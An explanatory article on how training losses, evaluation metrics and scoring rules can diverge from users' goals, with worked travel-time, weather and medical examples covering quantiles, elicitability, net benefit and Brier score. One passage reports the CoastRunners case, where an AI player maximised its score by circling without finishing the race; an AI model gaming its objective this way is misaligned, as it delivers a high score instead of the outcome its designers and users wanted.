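# Proxy metrics and users' goals in predictive and decision-support systems

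## How predictions are scored and where scoring can miss the goal

Predictive systems estimate things that people do not yet know, such as how long a drive will take, whether it will rain tomorrow or how likely a patient is to fall ill. Some are also decision-support systems, meaning software that informs a person's choice. For example, a navigation app proposes a route, which the driver can take or ignore. Developers build most such systems by choosing a number that measures performance and adjusting the system to make that number as good as they can. They can usually compute the number from stored data. It is often much harder to compute whether users got what they hoped for, and a system can score well without giving them that.

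### Fitting a model and judging it

To build an app that predicts driving times, for example, developers start with records of past trips. Each record holds facts known at departure (distance, hour, weather) and the number of minutes the trip took. Those minutes are the target, the recorded quantity that the developers train the model to predict. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose settings determine whether rain adds two minutes or six to a predicted trip.

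To choose between settings, the developers need a loss function, which is a rule for how bad each possible error is. The two most common are absolute error, which is the size of the gap between prediction and outcome, and squared error, which is the square of that gap. Suppose the app predicts 30 minutes for each of three trips, and they take 28, 31 and 45 minutes. The absolute errors are 2, 1 and 15, an average of 6. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 225, an average of about 77, nearly all of it from the 45-minute trip.

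Training means making the average loss over past cases small. If yᵢ is the outcome of trip i, ŷᵢ the prediction for it and L the loss function, then over n trips the quantity to minimise is

(1/n) × [L(y₁, ŷ₁) + L(y₂, ŷ₂) + … + L(yₙ, ŷₙ)]

A computer calculates this average for the current parameters, changes them slightly in a direction that lowers it, and repeats until further changes stop helping. Developers assume that a model with a small average loss on past trips will also have one on future trips, which is reasonable as long as the future trips resemble the past ones. They usually test this assumption on trips that they kept out of training.

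For that test they may switch to a different number, the evaluation metric. The app's team might train on squared error and then report the share of trips that ended within five minutes of the prediction. The example above scores two out of three on that metric. Part of the reason for the switch is that training relies on small shifts in the parameters producing small changes in the loss, while a count of successes stays flat and then jumps. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that practitioners often report accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, but rarely train on it directly, using smoother substitutes instead.

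*Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019) named the mismatch between the loss used to train a model and the metric used to evaluate it. Researchers still encounter this problem. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) deals with survival prediction, which estimates the time until an event such as death. Developers in that field train models on losses that reward accurate probabilities, then evaluate them by how well they rank patients. *Metrics and scoring*, a guide for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, recommends choosing one suitable score for both training and evaluation.

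That advice is sound, but it leaves out the driver's goal, which is to arrive before the meeting starts. Neither the squared error nor the share of trips predicted to within five minutes measures whether the driver arrives on time. The training loss, the evaluation metric and the user's goal are separate, so a model can do well on the loss and the metric without meeting the user's goal.

### From a prediction to a choice

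A point prediction gives a single number or category, such as "The drive will take 34 minutes." A probabilistic prediction gives the chance of each possible outcome, as in "There is a 70% chance of rain." A point prediction reduces a range of possibilities to one value, and the best value depends on how errors are scored. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued that for point forecasting to be effective, someone must tell the forecaster in advance either the scoring rule or the quantity wanted, such as the mean.

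Probabilistic predictions can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather app is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days for which it gave a 30% chance of rain.

scikit-learn separates predicting from deciding, and the umbrella is its example too. The forecast supplies a chance of rain; the commuter still has to choose. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance exceeds 40% has a decision threshold of 40%, the predicted probability above which the user acts. Regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision available. If leaving the umbrella at home ends in a $15 cleaning bill, and carrying it would have been a nuisance worth $1, the regret is $14.

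### Three places where a gap can open

A system can score well and still miss the user's goal because of how the score weighs errors (the weighting gap), what the model predicts (the proxy gap), or what people do with the prediction (the use gap).

The easiest gap to see is in how errors are weighted. Squared error and absolute error both count ten minutes late the same as ten minutes early, but a traveller with a train to catch would rather wait ten minutes than miss it. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, notes that people may penalise errors in the two directions unequally, and warns against choosing squared error merely because it is traditional or the software's default. In a video from Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, he also says that laypeople see a big difference between a perfect prediction and one that is off by one, but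 hardly any between being off by four and off by five. Squared error does the opposite, adding 1 to the penalty for the step from zero to one and 9 for the step from four to five.

Weighting errors by how much they matter to the user can change whether a forecast is worth following. The World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, contains an invented year of daily rain forecasts. On 82 days rain was forecast and it rained, and on 222 days both forecast and weather were dry. There were 38 false alarms and 23 misses, so the forecasts were right 83% of the time. Suppose a commuter counts carrying an umbrella on a dry day as 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked as 10. Following the forecasts leads to 38 + 230 = 268 units over the year. Taking the umbrella every day leads to 260, one unit for each dry day,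 although a forecast of rain every day would be right only 29% of the time. This commuter would do better to ignore the more accurate forecast. The guide's own example is fog at airports, where a miss is so expensive that it may justify deliberate over-forecasting, even though scores based on squared error penalise this harshly.

The proxy gap arises earlier, when designers choose what to predict. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises or reports in place of the goal, as a dieter may track weight in place of health. Driving time is hardly a proxy, since drivers care about the minutes they spend on the road. A video site's logs record clicks and minutes watched, but not whether the video was worth watching. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives reasons to doubt that a click or reply shows value: people reply because a post made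 them angry, click to find out what something is, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. Even a model that predicted every click correctly would not show whether the videos were worth watching.

Optimising a proxy strongly can make it a worse measure of the goal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which developers trained an artificial player to maximise its score. The player circled endlessly, collecting a high score, and never finished the race. Gabriel warns that even when an objective is almost right, the outcome that scores best on it can be disastrous.

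The use gap opens after the prediction is made. Suppose a better weather model raises tomorrow's chance of rain from 70% to 90%, and it does rain. The forecast has improved by any sensible metric, but a commuter who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 40% would have taken it either way. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement), quality (it matches what happened) and value (it benefits the people who use it to make decisions). WMO gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. Conversely, a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet may still be very useful to the forecaster who has to warn the public. Palmer and Richardson (2014),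 in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's view that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions.

A system can have all of these problems at once, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a tool can predict the right thing and weigh errors as its user would, yet the user may never open it.

### What "what users want" can mean

So far the user's goal has been obvious, such as catching the train or staying dry. Often it isn't obvious, and "what users want" may mean what they say they want, what they do, or what serves their interests.

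A stated goal is what users say they want from a system when asked, such as "I want to eat less sugar." A revealed preference is what others infer users want from what they do, such as buying a doughnut. Neither the statement nor the purchase is enough to determine whether the doughnut serves the buyer's interests, which is a question about health and pleasure.

Economists have long studied preferences both by asking people what they want and by observing what they choose. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) points out that people often don't do what they said they would. Observed choices can mislead too, because they can differ from what *How are preferences revealed* (2008), by the economist John Beshears and colleagues, calls "normative" preferences, meaning the person's actual interests. The article lists five things that tend to cause this difference: passive choice, complexity,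 limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. A feed that plays the next video unless the viewer stops it involves at least passive choice.

People's stated preferences do sometimes conflict with their behaviour. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young American social media users who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They had screened out the four survey respondents who showed no such conflict, so the study provides evidence about how people explain the conflict but little about how common it is.

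Instructions can also fail to convey what a person wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. In the paper's experiment, 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that received only a person's 13 earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of that person's later choices, compared with 71% for an agent that received only the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions, though the instructions worked better for about a quarter of people. The experiment scored predictions against people's later choices, which people can regret as much as their earlier ones.

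Interests are the hardest of the three to identify. One approach is to look for people's "considered preferences", which *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) describes as the choices they would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Logs don't contain those choices, so they have to be inferred, and Gabriel notes that anyone who corrects the preferences they observe is no longer being strictly empirical. Correcting preferences also risks paternalism, but taking them as they are can harm people too. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on people who have learned to want less after long deprivation. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) presents the problem as a dialogue between designers at a fictional technology company. It concludes that engagement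 is easy to criticise as a measure but hard to replace with a good one, which still seems fair.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive side and a reflective one. When an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next; otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. In this model, a platform can lengthen people's sessions while making them worse off, even when its owners want only to make them happy. The result shows that this is possible, but finding out how many real platforms are in that position would take data. The result also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones.

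Benchmarks compare models on the same stored cases with the same metric, so they can show which model predicts the target best but not whether it was the right target. Reviews of practice count what developers do. For example, Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,610 conference papers by the metrics they reported. Such counts can show how common a practice is, but determining whether it harms anyone requires separate evidence.

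Controlled experiments assign people at random to different conditions, which makes them good at isolating a cause, such as the pattern of a model's errors. But they usually involve small stakes and artificial settings. Dietvorst concedes that preferences about error may not hold when a prediction has material consequences, such as arriving early or late. Field studies observe real users with real stakes, but many things change at once and the researcher controls few of them.

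In an audit, investigators examine the outputs of a working system, often by comparing them with records that its developers did not train on. Audits are good at exposing a proxy gap, but investigators can't use an audit alone to determine what would have happened under a different system. Trials come closest to showing this. Researchers randomly assign patients, cases or whole clinics to a tool or to usual practice and compare the outcomes, so a trial is the most direct test of the use gap. Strictly, the result applies only to the tool and group of users tested, and a trial that measures a proxy as its outcome has the same problems as the proxy.

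## What each measure of error asks a model to predict

Suppose records show that a trip to the airport takes 40 minutes with probability 0.40, 45 with probability 0.20, 50 with probability 0.15, 60 with probability 0.15 and 90 with probability 0.10. Depending on the loss function, the best single number for an app to display could be 40, 45, 50.5 or 60 minutes, even if its developers agree on these probabilities.

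The tool for comparing predictions is expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If Y is the travel time, x the prediction and L the loss function, then

expected loss of x = 0.40 × L(40, x) + 0.20 × L(45, x) + 0.15 × L(50, x) + 0.15 × L(60, x) + 0.10 × L(90, x)

The optimal point prediction is the x that makes this sum smallest.

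### The mean, the median and the mode

For squared error, the sum splits into two parts:

expected squared error of x = variance of Y + (mean of Y − x)²

The variance measures how widely the travel times spread, and it does not depend on x. The second part is zero when x equals the mean, so the mean is the best prediction. Here the mean is 16 + 9 + 7.5 + 9 + 9 = 50.5 minutes, even though the trip never takes 50.5 minutes. The expected squared error is about 220 for a prediction of 50.5, compared with 250 for 45 and 330 for 40.

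Raising the prediction by one minute increases the absolute error by a minute if the trip is no longer than the current prediction, and reduces it by a minute if the trip is longer. Raising the prediction therefore lowers the expected error as long as the probability of a longer trip is more than half. The probability that the trip takes longer than 40 minutes is 60%, and the probability that it takes longer than 45 is 40%, so the best prediction is 45. This is the median, the value that splits the probability in half. The median is much less sensitive than the mean to rare extreme values. If the worst trip took 190 minutes rather than 90, the mean would rise to 60.5 and the median would still be 45.

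Zero-one loss is 0 for an exactly correct prediction and 1 for any other. Its best prediction is the mode, the most probable value, which is 40 minutes and is right 40% of the time. The mode is hard to justify by the consequences of errors, though some people prefer it as a prediction. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, showed that when the outcome is one of several categories, zero-one loss is the only loss for which the most probable category is the best choice whatever the probabilities are.

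### When late minutes cost more than early ones

All three of these losses treat early and late errors alike. Suppose instead that each minute late costs c_late and each minute early costs c_early, and let F(x) be the probability that the trip takes x minutes or less. Allowing one more minute adds c_early to the cost with probability F(x) and saves c_late with probability 1 − F(x). The extra minute is worthwhile as long as

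c_late × (1 − F(x)) > c_early × F(x)

which rearranges to F(x) < c_late / (c_late + c_early). The traveller should therefore keep adding minutes until the probability of arriving on time reaches

α = c_late / (c_late + c_early)

Statisticians call the resulting value the α-quantile. If a minute late counts eight times as much as a minute early, α is 8/9, or about 0.89. The probability of being on time is 0.75 with an allowance of 50 minutes and 0.90 with 60, so the best allowance is 60 minutes.

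Developers can train a model to predict this number directly by using the quantile loss, which Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, give in essentially this form:

- α × (y − x) if the outcome y is larger than the prediction x
- (1 − α) × (x − y) otherwise

With α = 1/2, this is half the absolute error, so the best prediction is again the median. In the airport example, with penalties of 8 and 1 per minute, the expected penalty is 62 for an allowance of 45 minutes, 36.5 for 60 and 39.5 for 90.

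| How the loss treats errors | Best prediction | Chance of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|
| Only an exact hit counts | 40 minutes (mode) | 40% |
| Absolute error | 45 minutes (median) | 60% |
| Squared error | 50.5 minutes (mean) | 75% |
| A late minute costs eight early ones | 60 minutes (8/9-quantile) | 90% |

An app trained on absolute error would be right by that measure to show 45 minutes, but a traveller who allowed exactly that long would be late on 40% of trips.

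The traveller doesn't need to know precisely how much worse lateness is than waiting. An allowance of 60 minutes is best whenever a minute of lateness is between 3 and 9 times as bad as a minute of waiting. Whether the harm grows with each minute of lateness may matter more, since missing a flight by one minute is usually as bad as missing it by thirty. If the harm of missing a flight is fixed, and each minute of waiting adds the same harm, then allowing 90 minutes is better than allowing 60 once a missed flight is worse than 270 minutes of waiting, as many travellers would say it is.

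### Why forecasters need to know the score in advance

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* simulates what happens when people ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset. The statistician knows how the values arise and always predicts the true mean. The optimist predicts 5 every day and the pessimist 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73. But the pessimist does best on absolute error, narrowly (0.96 to the statistician's 0.97), and on absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the outcome, by a wide margin. The optimist does best on the measure that divides the error by the forecast instead.

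The two winners know nothing about the asset on any particular day. They win because the statistician predicts a mean, which isn't the best number for those three losses. Gneiting then adds a fourth forecaster, who knows what the statistician knows and also knows the loss beforehand. This forecaster does at least as well as everyone else on every measure. For absolute percentage error, the fourth forecaster predicts practically zero, because such a forecast is never wrong by more than 100%, whereas a sensible forecast can be wrong by many thousands of per cent on a day when the value is tiny. It's hard to imagine a user wanting that forecast.

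A ranking of forecasters means little without the advance instructions that Gneiting calls for, because a forecaster may score badly just because they predicted a different quantity from the one being scored. Gneiting gives the example of the US Census Bureau's plan to judge its population estimates by several measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Different estimates minimise these two measures, so no procedure could be designed to do best on both.

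Someone who names a quantity also has to choose a scoring function that fits it. (A scoring function is a loss function that people use to judge forecasts.) Let T(F) be the requested quantity for a probability distribution F, and S(x, y) the penalty for predicting x when y happens. The scoring function S is consistent for T if, for every distribution F under consideration and every alternative prediction x,

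expected value of S(T(F), Y) ≤ expected value of S(x, Y), when Y follows F

An error measure is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if forecasters can't expect to do better than by reporting that quantity for the distribution they believe in. It is strictly consistent if every other prediction does worse in expectation. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean if the variance is finite, and the quantile loss is strictly consistent for the α-quantile under a similar condition.

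A mismatch between the error measure and the quantity forecasters report can reverse a ranking, even when the forecasters are well informed. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products whose time to failure was the sum of three random parts. Two forecasters knew the first two parts. One described the third correctly, while the other underestimated it. When both reported means, the forecaster who underestimated the third part had the lower average absolute error, 0.706 months against 0.729. The distribution had a long right tail, so its median lay below its mean, and forecasts that were too low happened to fall closer to the median. When both reported medians, the forecaster who described the third part correctly had the lower error, 0.686 months against 0.754.

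Organisations sometimes publish forecasts without having decided what they are forecasting. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, reports that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for a daily maximum temperature but had no policy on whether that meant a mean, a median or something else. A team at the bureau thought the public would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and an error of 4°C. It also thought the public would prefer an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to an error of 8°C followed by one of 4°C. Absolute error violates the first preference and squared error violates the second. The team chose Huber loss, which satisfies both. It grows like squared error up to a set limit (here 3°C) and linearly beyond it.

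In the airport example, the best prediction under Huber loss lies between the median and the mean. With a limit of 10 minutes, it is about 46.7 minutes. The bureau had anecdotal evidence about the public, so it could have misjudged people's preferences.

### Quantities that no scoring function can pick out

A quantity is elicitable if at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for it. Means, medians and other quantiles are elicitable, but some familiar quantities aren't.

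The variance is the easiest to check, and it isn't elicitable on its own. If one prediction has the lowest expected score under each of two distributions, it also has the lowest expected score under any mixture of them, because the mixture's expected score is a weighted average of the other two. So if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, their mixtures must have that value too. The variance doesn't meet this condition. If one route always takes 40 minutes and another always takes 60, each has a variance of zero, but a driver who chooses between them by tossing a coin faces a variance of 100. A model can instead predict the mean of Y and the mean of Y², which are both elicitable, and the variance can be calculated from them. In the airport example that gives 2,770 − 50.5² = 219.75.

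Zero-one loss works for the mode in the airport example because there are only five possible times. If the trip could take any length of time, measured exactly, every prediction would have zero probability of being exactly right, so all predictions would have the same expected loss. Gneiting left open whether another scoring function would work. Heinrich (2014) proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that none does for continuous outcomes in general.

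Heinrich's proof relied on distributions with a very tall peak so thin that hardly any observations would fall in it, so it left open whether a consistent score for the mode might exist for the smoother distributions that researchers usually assume. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that none exists even for continuous distributions with a single peak. Their argument starts with travel times spread almost evenly between 40 and 60 minutes. If there is a slight peak at 45, a consistent score must give a better expected score to a prediction of 45 than to one of 55, and if the peak is at 55, it must do the reverse. As the peaks shrink, both cases approach the same flat distribution, so on that distribution the two predictions must have equal expected scores. Repeating this for other intervals shows that the score can't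 depend on the prediction at all, except on a negligible set of outcomes, so it can't be used to find the mode.

Developers often use a tolerance band instead, counting a prediction as right if it falls within c minutes of the outcome. The previous section's example of an evaluation metric, the share of trips within five minutes of the prediction, is a measure of this kind. The best prediction is then the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that contains the most probability. In the airport example, a band of five minutes either way gives 45, since the interval from 40 to 50 contains 75% of the probability, and a band of ten minutes gives 50. Neither prediction is the mode, which may be acceptable to someone who is indifferent to errors of up to ten minutes. But the width of the band is a substantive choice, because it changes the best prediction.

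In theory, narrowing the band brings its midpoint closer to the mode, but fewer observations then fall inside the band. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, tested this on a distribution with two peaks, drawing 10,000 observations in each of 1,000 trials. With bands of 0.1 or less either way, the estimate was closer to the true mode than to the other peak in only 424 to 447 of the trials. The two peaks were almost equally high, which makes this an unusually hard test. They also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, no fixed number of elicitable quantities is enough to calculate the mode, whereas the variance can be calculated this way.

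### A scoring function as a collection of decisions

Naming the quantity doesn't settle which score to use, because each elicitable quantity has many consistent scoring functions. For the mean, they are essentially the functions

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is any convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Two developers who both want the mean can choose different functions φ and disagree about which model is better.

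*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) made this variety easier to understand by breaking the scores down into simple decisions. For example, a traveller has exactly 55 minutes until check-in closes and can either drive or take an expensive train that is always on time. The traveller takes the train if an app predicts that the drive will take more than 55 minutes. A traveller who drives when the road takes longer than that misses the flight, with a penalty of α. A traveller who takes the train when the road would have been fast enough wastes the fare, with a penalty of 1 − α. Other travellers face the same choice with different deadlines.

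Suppose the app predicts 45 minutes and the drive takes 60. The prediction misleads every traveller whose deadline is at least 45 but less than 60 minutes away, and no others. If there is one traveller for each minute, the penalties add up to 15 × α, which is the quantile loss. The quantile loss is therefore the total penalty for a population whose deadlines are evenly spread. Ehm and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every consistent scoring function for a quantile is a weighted sum of these elementary penalties. Choosing a scoring function therefore means choosing how much weight to give users with each deadline.

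For the mean, the elementary decision is whether to invest by paying a fixed price θ for an uncertain return y. The investor pays if the forecast is higher than θ. If the forecast leads to the wrong choice, the regret is the gap between y and θ. With a forecast of 45 and a return of 60, adding up this gap over all prices between 45 and 60 gives 112.5, which is half the squared error of 225. Squared error counts large errors so heavily because a larger error leads to the wrong choice at more prices, and to greater regret at many of them.

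If one forecast does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well for everyone and under every consistent score. Statisticians then say that it dominates the other. In the airport example, some travellers consider a missed flight eight times as bad as a wasted fare. For one with a deadline of 55 minutes, a constant prediction of 45 has an expected penalty of 8 × 0.25 = 2, compared with 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 for a constant prediction of 60. The prediction of 60 is also better at every other deadline between 45 and 60, and the two lead to the same choices at all other deadlines, so 60 dominates 45 for these travellers.

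Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecast's average penalty against the threshold, in a chart they call a Murphy diagram. If the curves cross, each forecast is better for some users. In the simulation of product failures, one forecaster had good information but predicted failures too late, while another used poorer information correctly. The first forecaster's probabilities were more useful for decisions with thresholds of up to about 6.5 months, and the second's were more useful beyond 7 months, so users planning for next month should choose a different forecaster from users planning for next year.

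In theory, a forecaster who has all of a rival's information and more, and uses it perfectly, dominates the rival, but real models are rarely that good. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, a paper on predicting means with applications in insurance, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) state, without giving a count, that the non-crossing curves needed for dominance are very rare in practice. If they are right, the usual claim that one model is "more accurate" than another implicitly favours some users over others.

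Meteorologists designed the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), a rain score used to evaluate weather models, so that a forecaster gains nothing by always predicting the same thing, such as dry weather in a desert. Scores of this type do this by tying the penalties for errors to the local climate. In the simplest version, with only rain or no rain, a place where it rains on 10% of days has a penalty of 0.9 for missing rain and 0.1 for a false alarm. The best policy there is to forecast rain whenever its probability exceeds 10%. Where it rains on 60% of days, the cut-off is 60%, so a 30% chance of rain should become a forecast of "rain" in the first place and "no rain" in the second. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, found the same pattern for SEEPS itself, which can favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates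 and much drier ones in wet climates even when the underlying probabilities are identical. A model can thus improve its score by shifting its forecasts without having learned anything new about the weather, and the shift doesn't help a cyclist who dislikes getting wet equally in both places.

### The case for the mean

The mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts, whether or not the parts are related. The other answers lack this property, even though the mean looks like a poor compromise in the airport example. A taxi company that makes 1,000 of these airport trips should expect to pay its drivers for 50,500 minutes. Adding up medians would give 45,000, about 11% too low, and adding up modes would give 40,000. Adding medians gives the wrong median even for two trips. If the trip there and the trip back are independent and have the same five probabilities, the median of the total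 is 95 minutes, not 90.

The mean therefore suits whoever bears the total cost, such as the taxi company or an insurer that covers all its claims. In the taxi company's accounts, a long trip and several short ones cancel out. Ehm and colleagues' investor is in the same position, since gains and losses count in proportion to their size. A traveller with one flight to catch can't offset today's delay against last month's clear roads. So squared error can suit the company that runs a system without suiting any of its customers. Gneiting prefers to forecast the whole distribution, from which the company can take the mean and each traveller can take a suitable quantile.

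The choice of error measure matters much less when the distribution of outcomes is symmetric with a single peak. Suppose the trip took 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60 minutes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean, median and mode would all be 50. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* cites a theorem by the economist Clive Granger that covers continuous outcomes with this kind of distribution. The centre is an optimal prediction under any loss that is the same for early and late errors of equal size and doesn't shrink as errors grow. Squared error, absolute error and Huber loss therefore all lead to the same prediction. If the distribution is symmetric but has two peaks, the centre is still optimal under these three measures, but one of the peaks can be a better prediction under a narrow tolerance band.

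Symmetric outcomes don't help when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. With these symmetric travel times, the traveller for whom one minute late is as bad as eight minutes early should still allow 55 minutes, not 50. Travel times are also seldom symmetric, because an accident can add an hour to a 40-minute drive, far more than an empty road can save.

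## Yes-or-no decisions and the costs that accuracy assumes

A traveller can allow any number of minutes for a drive, but a doctor who learns that a patient has a 15% risk of cancer often has only two options, such as doing a biopsy or not. The doctor can then be wrong in two ways, by treating a healthy patient (a false alarm) or by leaving an ill one untreated (a miss). Accuracy counts these errors equally, but which of two models is better can depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

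### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a treatment's side effects cause 1 unit of harm, whether or not the patient is ill, and the treatment prevents an illness that would cause 10 units.

| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1 | 1 |
| Don't treat | 10 | 0 |

If the patient is ill with probability p, treating causes 1 unit of harm and not treating causes 10p units on average, so treating is better when p is above 10%. Flores and colleagues trace this kind of table to A. Ångström's 1922 paper on weather warnings. Granger and the economist Hashem Pesaran later pointed out in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* that textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned judging forecasts by the decisions based on them.

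Only the differences within each column matter. Let c_miss be the extra harm of leaving an ill patient untreated (here 10 − 1 = 9) and c_false the extra harm of treating a healthy one (here 1 − 0 = 1). Treating is better when

p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_false

which rearranges to

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

A threshold of 10% means that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. To choose a threshold, *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests asking a doctor for the maximum number of patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. If the answer is ten, the threshold is 10%.

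The rule relies on calibrated probabilities. If a model predicts 5% for a group of patients of whom 15% are ill, a doctor with a threshold of 10% will wrongly leave them untreated. But calibration matters only around the threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out. The same doctor would treat patients whose real risk is 90% even if the model predicted 40%.

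### Net benefit and decision curves

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the threshold is 10%. Model A flags 90 ill patients and 210 healthy ones for treatment. Model B flags 50 ill patients and 10 healthy ones. B is right about 940 patients and A about only 780, but A misses 10 ill patients while B misses 50. If each miss counts as 9 units of harm and each false alarm as 1, A's errors total 300 units and B's total 460.

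Medical researchers usually express this comparison as net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, derived from the threshold at which a patient would choose treatment. For n patients and a threshold of t,

net benefit = (ill patients flagged / n) − (healthy patients flagged / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset the benefit of finding one ill patient. A's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.210/9 = 0.067, and B's is 0.050 − 0.010/9 = 0.049.

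| | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 210 | 78% | 0.067 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 94% | 0.049 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |

The gap of 0.018 is equivalent to finding 18 more ill patients per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. A would be less accurate than even a policy of treating no one.

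A finds 40 more ill patients than B but raises 200 more false alarms, which is five for each extra patient found. If the flags stay the same, A is better for doctors who think a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below about 17%. B is still the better choice for other doctors.

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, along with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. A model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve lies above both lines. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, describe two models that predict prostate cancer in men with a high level of PSA, a protein in the blood. One model was better at ranking the men by risk but was somewhat miscalibrated, which made it hard to choose between them.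 The decision curve showed that neither model was better than biopsying every man at any threshold up to about 30%. Few men would need a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so the better ranking was of little use.

### The costs behind other metrics

To put the common metrics on one scale, Flores and colleagues make the costs of the two errors add up to 1, so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. The average regret per patient is then

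R(t) = t × (share of patients who are false alarms) + (1 − t) × (share of patients who are misses)

Net benefit equals the share of patients who are ill minus R(t) / (1 − t), where R(t) is the regret at threshold t. At any single threshold, the model with the highest net benefit therefore also has the lowest regret.

Accuracy is 1 − 2R when R weights misses and false alarms equally, as a 50% threshold implies. For model A, R is then 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.11, so accuracy is 78%. A developer who flags patients at a 10% threshold treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but then treats the two as equally bad by reporting accuracy. Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common metric in machine learning papers. In their example of prostate cancer screening, using accuracy amounts to assuming that erectile dysfunction caused by treatment is half as bad as death.

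Other metrics, such as the Brier score, average regret over many thresholds. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, with the outcome counted as 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 30% for a patient who is in fact ill. Doctors with thresholds below 30% treat the patient and have no regret. Doctors with higher thresholds don't treat, and their regret is 0.6 at a threshold of 40% and 0.1 at a threshold of 90%. If doctors' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average regret is 0.7² / 2 = 0.245, half the squared error. The same holds for healthy patients, so the Brier score is twice the average regret over all thresholds, weighted equally.

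Log loss is −ln(p) for an ill patient and −ln(1 − p) for a healthy one. It also averages regret over all thresholds, but weights each threshold t in proportion to 1 / (t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. If a model lowers its prediction for an ill patient from 1% to 0.01%, the squared error rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, while the log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Log loss is therefore a sensible choice if some users would act on very small risks.

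The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. This seems to have nothing to do with costs. But the statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that for a calibrated model, the AUC also depends on an average of regret, with thresholds distributed like the model's own predictions. If π is the share of patients who are ill,

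AUC = 1 − (average regret) / (2π(1 − π))

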